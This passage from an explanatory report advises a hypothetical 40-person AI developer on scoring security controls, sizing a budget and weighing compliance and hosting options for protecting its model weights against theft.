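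If P, D and R are the three ratings and H is the seriousness of a technique, the score of a control is the sum over all techniques of

H × (0.4P + 0.3D + 0.3R)

A control with several parts gets one score for the parts that do something and another for the parts that only define or document it. For example, the rule for managing user accounts has 11 parts. The active parts score 63.25 each and the others 20.63 each, but each value counts only once, so the total is 83.88. This keeps a control from ranking higher just because it is split into more parts.

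A small firm can do a rough version in an afternoon. The next table uses invented numbers, where 3 means a significant effect, 2 a moderate one and 1 a limited one. The seriousness of each attack is in brackets.

| Control | Stolen passwords (5) | Old software (4) | Copying by an employee (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Fast updates | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
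| Alerts based on access logs | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 11.1 |

Hardware keys protect very well against stolen passwords, so they score 5 × 0.4 × 3 = 6 points. Alerts score highest because they help detect and respond to all three attacks, though they don't protect against any.

The score doesn't include cost, so the firm should compare the points it gets per dollar. If the keys cost $4,000, the updates $13,000 in staff time and the alerts $40,000, the firm gets 1.5 points per $1,000 from the keys, 0.37 from the updates and 0.28 from the alerts, and should buy the keys first.

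FedRAMP's scoring weights also suit model theft poorly, because they were designed for government systems, where a quick response can often limit the damage. A response achieves little once someone has stolen a 28-gigabyte model. If the firm gives protection a weight of 0.7, detection 0.2 and response 0.1, the scores become 10.5 for keys, 8.4 for updates and 6.1 for alerts, which reverses the alerts' original ranking even before considering price.

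The method also adds up scores as if controls didn't overlap, but once everyone has a hardware key, alerts about stolen passwords are worth much less. The firm should therefore recalculate after each purchase, leaving out the attacks it has already dealt with.

### A budget for a firm of 40

A hypothetical firm with 40 employees and a specialist model would lose $10 million if the model's weights were stolen. It estimates a 20% chance of theft each year with its present security, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the firm should spend at most about 37% of that loss, or about $740,000 a year, on additional protection.

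Official hourly rates give a reasonable basis for the budget. When the US Defense Department estimated what its contractors would pay to prove their security, it used $86.24 an hour for an IT specialist at a small company and $190.52 for a director, both including benefits, and $260.28 for an outside security provider, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The table's prices for software, keys and the on-call contract are assumptions.

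| Item | What it pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | One full-time security engineer ($179,000), two hours of a director's time a week ($20,000), and six hours of training for each employee at $95 an hour ($23,000) | $222,000 |
| Keys and access | Two hardware keys per person at $50, and access software at $30 per person per month | $18,000 |
| Logging | Software and storage for access logs and alerts | $40,000 |
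| Outside tests | 200 hours of attacks by hired professionals | $52,000 |
| Incident response | An outside team on call at all hours for $5,000 a month, and 32 hours of joint practice | $68,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

The firm buys on-call cover from an outside team, which RAND's SL2 list allows, because it can't afford to provide its own. Keeping one specialist at a desk around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, would cost about $755,000 at the official rate, more than its entire spending limit.

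Specialists at AI companies often earn much more than the official rate. If the engineer costs $400,000 a year, the figure used earlier for large developers, the total rises to about $621,000. That is still below the limit but leaves the firm little for unexpected expenses.

The firm need not spend up to the limit. Spending $400,000 is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than four percentage points. If it lowers the chance from 20% to 8%, the firm reduces its expected losses by $1.2 million a year. A second engineer would then have to lower the chance of theft by another 1.8 points to be worth the salary, and the firm may do better to spend that money on its product.

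The budget depends heavily on two uncertain guesses, the loss and the chance of theft. The table shows the limit for other values.

| Yearly chance of theft | Loss of $1 million | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18,000 | $184,000 | $552,000 |
| 10% | $37,000 | $368,000 | $1.1 million |
| 20% | $74,000 | $736,000 | $2.2 million |

With $18,000, the firm can buy hardware keys and about 50 hours of outside advice, which would cover automatic updates and a check of its cloud settings. With $184,000, it could afford a half-time engineer, keys, access software, and a 100-hour test, leaving about $50,000 for logging and an on-call contract. The order of spending is the same for both budgets, but the firm stops earlier with the smaller one.

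### What official standards cost a small firm

RAND's SL3 list refers to two US defence standards that have official cost estimates. It includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as a future addition. NIST SP 800-171 contains 110 requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and the Defense Department uses CMMC to check that its contractors meet them. CMMC Level 2 uses the same requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024).

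| What a small company pays for | Initial cost | Cost per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the 110 NIST requirements | $175,700 | $103,800 |
| Assessing itself for Level 2, every three years | $34,277 | $1,459 |
| Or having outsiders assess it for Level 2, every three years | $101,752 | $1,459 |
| Meeting the 24 extra requirements of Level 3 | $2.7 million | $490,000 |

The Defense Department's figures for Level 2 cover only the assessment, not the cost of meeting the requirements, because contractors should have met them by the end of 2017. A firm that starts from nothing therefore has to add the costs in the first row, which come from a different rule for civilian contractors. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Controlled Unclassified Information Rule Standardizes and Extends Cybersecurity Requirements*, the government assumed 1,560 hours of work in the first year and 1,040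 in each later year, plus $27,500 for hardware and software initially and $5,000 a year afterwards.

The work would take about three quarters of a full-time job in the first year and half a job afterwards, so the hypothetical firm's engineer could do it and still have time for measures specific to weights. Over three years, meeting the requirements and passing an outside assessment would cost about $488,000, or $163,000 a year.

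The official figures may be too low. The first-year estimate leaves about 14 hours for each requirement, which seems short for a task such as setting up and checking access logs. Companies also told the Defense Department that its earlier estimates for CMMC were too low, and in response the department added more preparation time and paid consultants to them.

Level 3 is much more expensive, with extra requirements that cost an average of $760,000 a year over ten years. After the $400,000 programme, the invented firm still has an 8% yearly chance of theft, and Level 3 would have to remove almost all of that risk to pay for itself. RAND's 24-person SL3 team would cost about $4.3 million a year at the official rate, more than twice the firm's original expected loss.

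The firm should therefore aim to meet all of SL2 and add the parts of SL3 that mostly require discipline, such as short access lists, second approvals and a ban on reading the weight files directly. It shouldn't claim to be at SL3. If theft of the model would seriously harm other people, this compromise isn't good enough, and the firm should consider the alternatives below.

A firm that doesn't sell to the Defense Department doesn't need a CMMC certificate and can use the list of requirements for free. Contractors currently only have to assess themselves, because the government paused its plan to require outside assessments from November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The pause doesn't change the security requirements. A task force will look for ways to lower the barriers for small companies.

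Firms should check which revision of the NIST standard applies to them. Defence contracts still use the second, while the proposed rule for civilian contractors requires the third, as Mayer Brown explains. The third revision came out in May 2024 and covers additional topics, so the cost estimates above, which are for the second, may be too low for it. A firm with no government customers might as well start with the third.

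### What a cloud provider protects and what it doesn't

Renting machines from a large cloud provider is often the best security purchase a small firm can make. Guarding its own server room around the clock would take 8,760 staff hours a year, or about $263,000 at an assumed $30 an hour. A cloud provider spreads such costs over many customers, and its guarded data centres are enough for SL2.

| Task | The provider | The firm |
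|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | Guards them and controls who enters | Chooses a provider with a suitable approval |
| Encryption | Supplies encrypted storage and a system for keys | Switches it on and decides who may use the keys |
| Access | Supplies login tools | Gives and removes permissions |
| Logs | Can record every access | Switches recording on and reacts to alerts |
| Updates | Updates the underlying systems | Updates the software it installs |
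| People | Vets and trains its own staff | Vets and trains its own staff |

Most of the mistakes that lead to stray copies and open servers fall in the right-hand column. A firm that moves its weights to a well-guarded data centre but still lets everyone log in with a password has left the easiest way in unchanged.

FedRAMP approvals can help a firm choose a cloud provider. The programme has several baselines, and the proposed rule for civilian contractors would require cloud services that hold sensitive government information to meet the equivalent of the Moderate baseline. A small developer can apply the same minimum without inspecting a data centre. The approval covers only the provider's share of the security responsibilities.

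Ordinary cloud services are no longer enough at SL3, where RAND asks for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and for machines that the firm doesn't share with other customers. Some providers rent out dedicated machines, so a small firm can use them without adopting the rest of SL3. Whether they are worthwhile depends mainly on the price, since an attacker who shares a machine with the firm still has to break through the separation between customers.

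Using a cloud provider also adds risk. RAND cites ChaosDB, an attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed remote takeover of customers' accounts, and a 2023 case in which intruders used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read the email of dozens of organisations. The second break-in at Fireworks AI in 2026 also began at an outside cloud provider. A 40-person firm would probably still protect its own servers less well than Microsoft would, but it should avoid spreading its weights over several providers, because a thief could steal them from whichever is least secure.

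### When a state is the likely attacker

Some small firms have models that interest foreign governments, such as models that analyse satellite images or design new materials. These firms can't reach SL4, because the security team alone would be more than twice the size of the invented firm.

Suppose a state wants the invented firm's model, so the firm has a 40% chance each year of having it stolen despite its $400,000 security programme. The firm has four realistic options, and the numbers in the table are again invented.

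| Option | Extra cost or lost sales per year | Chance of theft | Loss from a theft | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | None | 40% | $10 million | $4.0 million |
| Host the weights with a better-protected partner | $0.8 million | 15% | $10 million | $2.3 million |
| Hold a less valuable model | $1.2 million | 40% | $5 million | $3.2 million |
| Delay the most valuable ability | $2.0 million | 40% | $4 million | $3.6 million |

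Hosting with a partner is the cheapest option here, and it is better than accepting the risk as long as the partner's chance of losing the weights is below 32%. The firm has to move every copy, because if it keeps one on its own research servers, a state will target that copy and the $800,000 will be wasted. The partner's employees might also steal the model, and the partner is a more attractive target than any single firm because it holds many firms' models. A firm should ask which attackers the partner's defences have withstood in tests, and who at the partner can read the files.

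Small developers may eventually find more secure partners to host their models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special SL5 data centres that run finished models for users, with one-way data connections at critical points. It argues that builders could start today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than RAND's judgement two years earlier that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, so a small commercial firm may have to wait for a place. The firm would also still need a safe place for training, because the centres would protect only finished models.

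The ranking changes if a theft would hurt other people. Suppose a state could use the full model to do $20 million of damage to others, but could do nothing harmful with the less valuable version. Accepting the risk then costs society an average of $12 million a year, hosting with the partner costs $5.3 million, and holding the less valuable model still costs $3.2 million. Delaying the ability until people can download an equivalent costs $3.6 million and also avoids the additional harm. A firm with a dangerous model should therefore consider what it could leave out of the model before it looks for a better host.

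Accepting the risk of theft is reasonable when it would mostly hurt the firm itself. The firm should tell the people who rely on the model, such as investors and customers who have trained versions on their own data. A short statement is enough, such as "We protect the weights against criminals and careless staff, but not against foreign intelligence services." Anthropic publishes a similar limitation about much more capable models. Customers can then decide whether to keep their data out of the model, and those who accept the risk have less reason to complain later.

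### Signs that the level needs a review

A small firm should review its security level at least once a year and whenever something important changes. Few small firms employ anyone whose job includes noticing such changes, so it helps to list the signs of change in advance and make one person responsible for watching for them.

| Sign | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show a new dangerous ability | Other people may now bear most of the loss | Stop making copies and reassess before release |
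| Sales or the model's value double | The expected loss and the spending limit double too | Recalculate the budget |
| The firm wins a defence or government customer | States may become interested, and contracts may bring new rules | Reconsider who might attack |
| A customer wants the weights on its own machines | The firm loses control of a copy | Price the risk or refuse |
| The firm changes its cloud provider or is bought by another company | Old tests no longer describe the system | Test again |
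| A supplier reports a break-in | Attackers may hold the firm's keys | Replace all keys that day, then search the logs |
| Someone with access leaves on bad terms | The person knows where the files are | End access at once and check recent copying |
| Cheap AI tools can carry out attacks that used to need a team | Lone criminals become more capable | Move the software measures up the list |
| An equally good model becomes free to download | A theft would cost much less | Lower the spending |

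The firm should act on some signs before any review. If the logs show that someone has copied the files, it should cut off access, call its outside response team and report the theft to the police, as RAND's SL2 list requires for severe breaches. It can decide on a new security level once it knows how the thief got in.

Firms often forget the last sign in the table because nobody complains about too much security for an old model. Suppose a free rival model reduces the loss from a theft from $10 million to $1 million, and the chance of theft without the programme is still 20%. By lowering that chance to 8%, the programme would save only $120,000 a year, less than a third of its cost. The firm could keep the hardware keys and updates, which also protect its customers' data and its payroll, and move the engineer to the next model.
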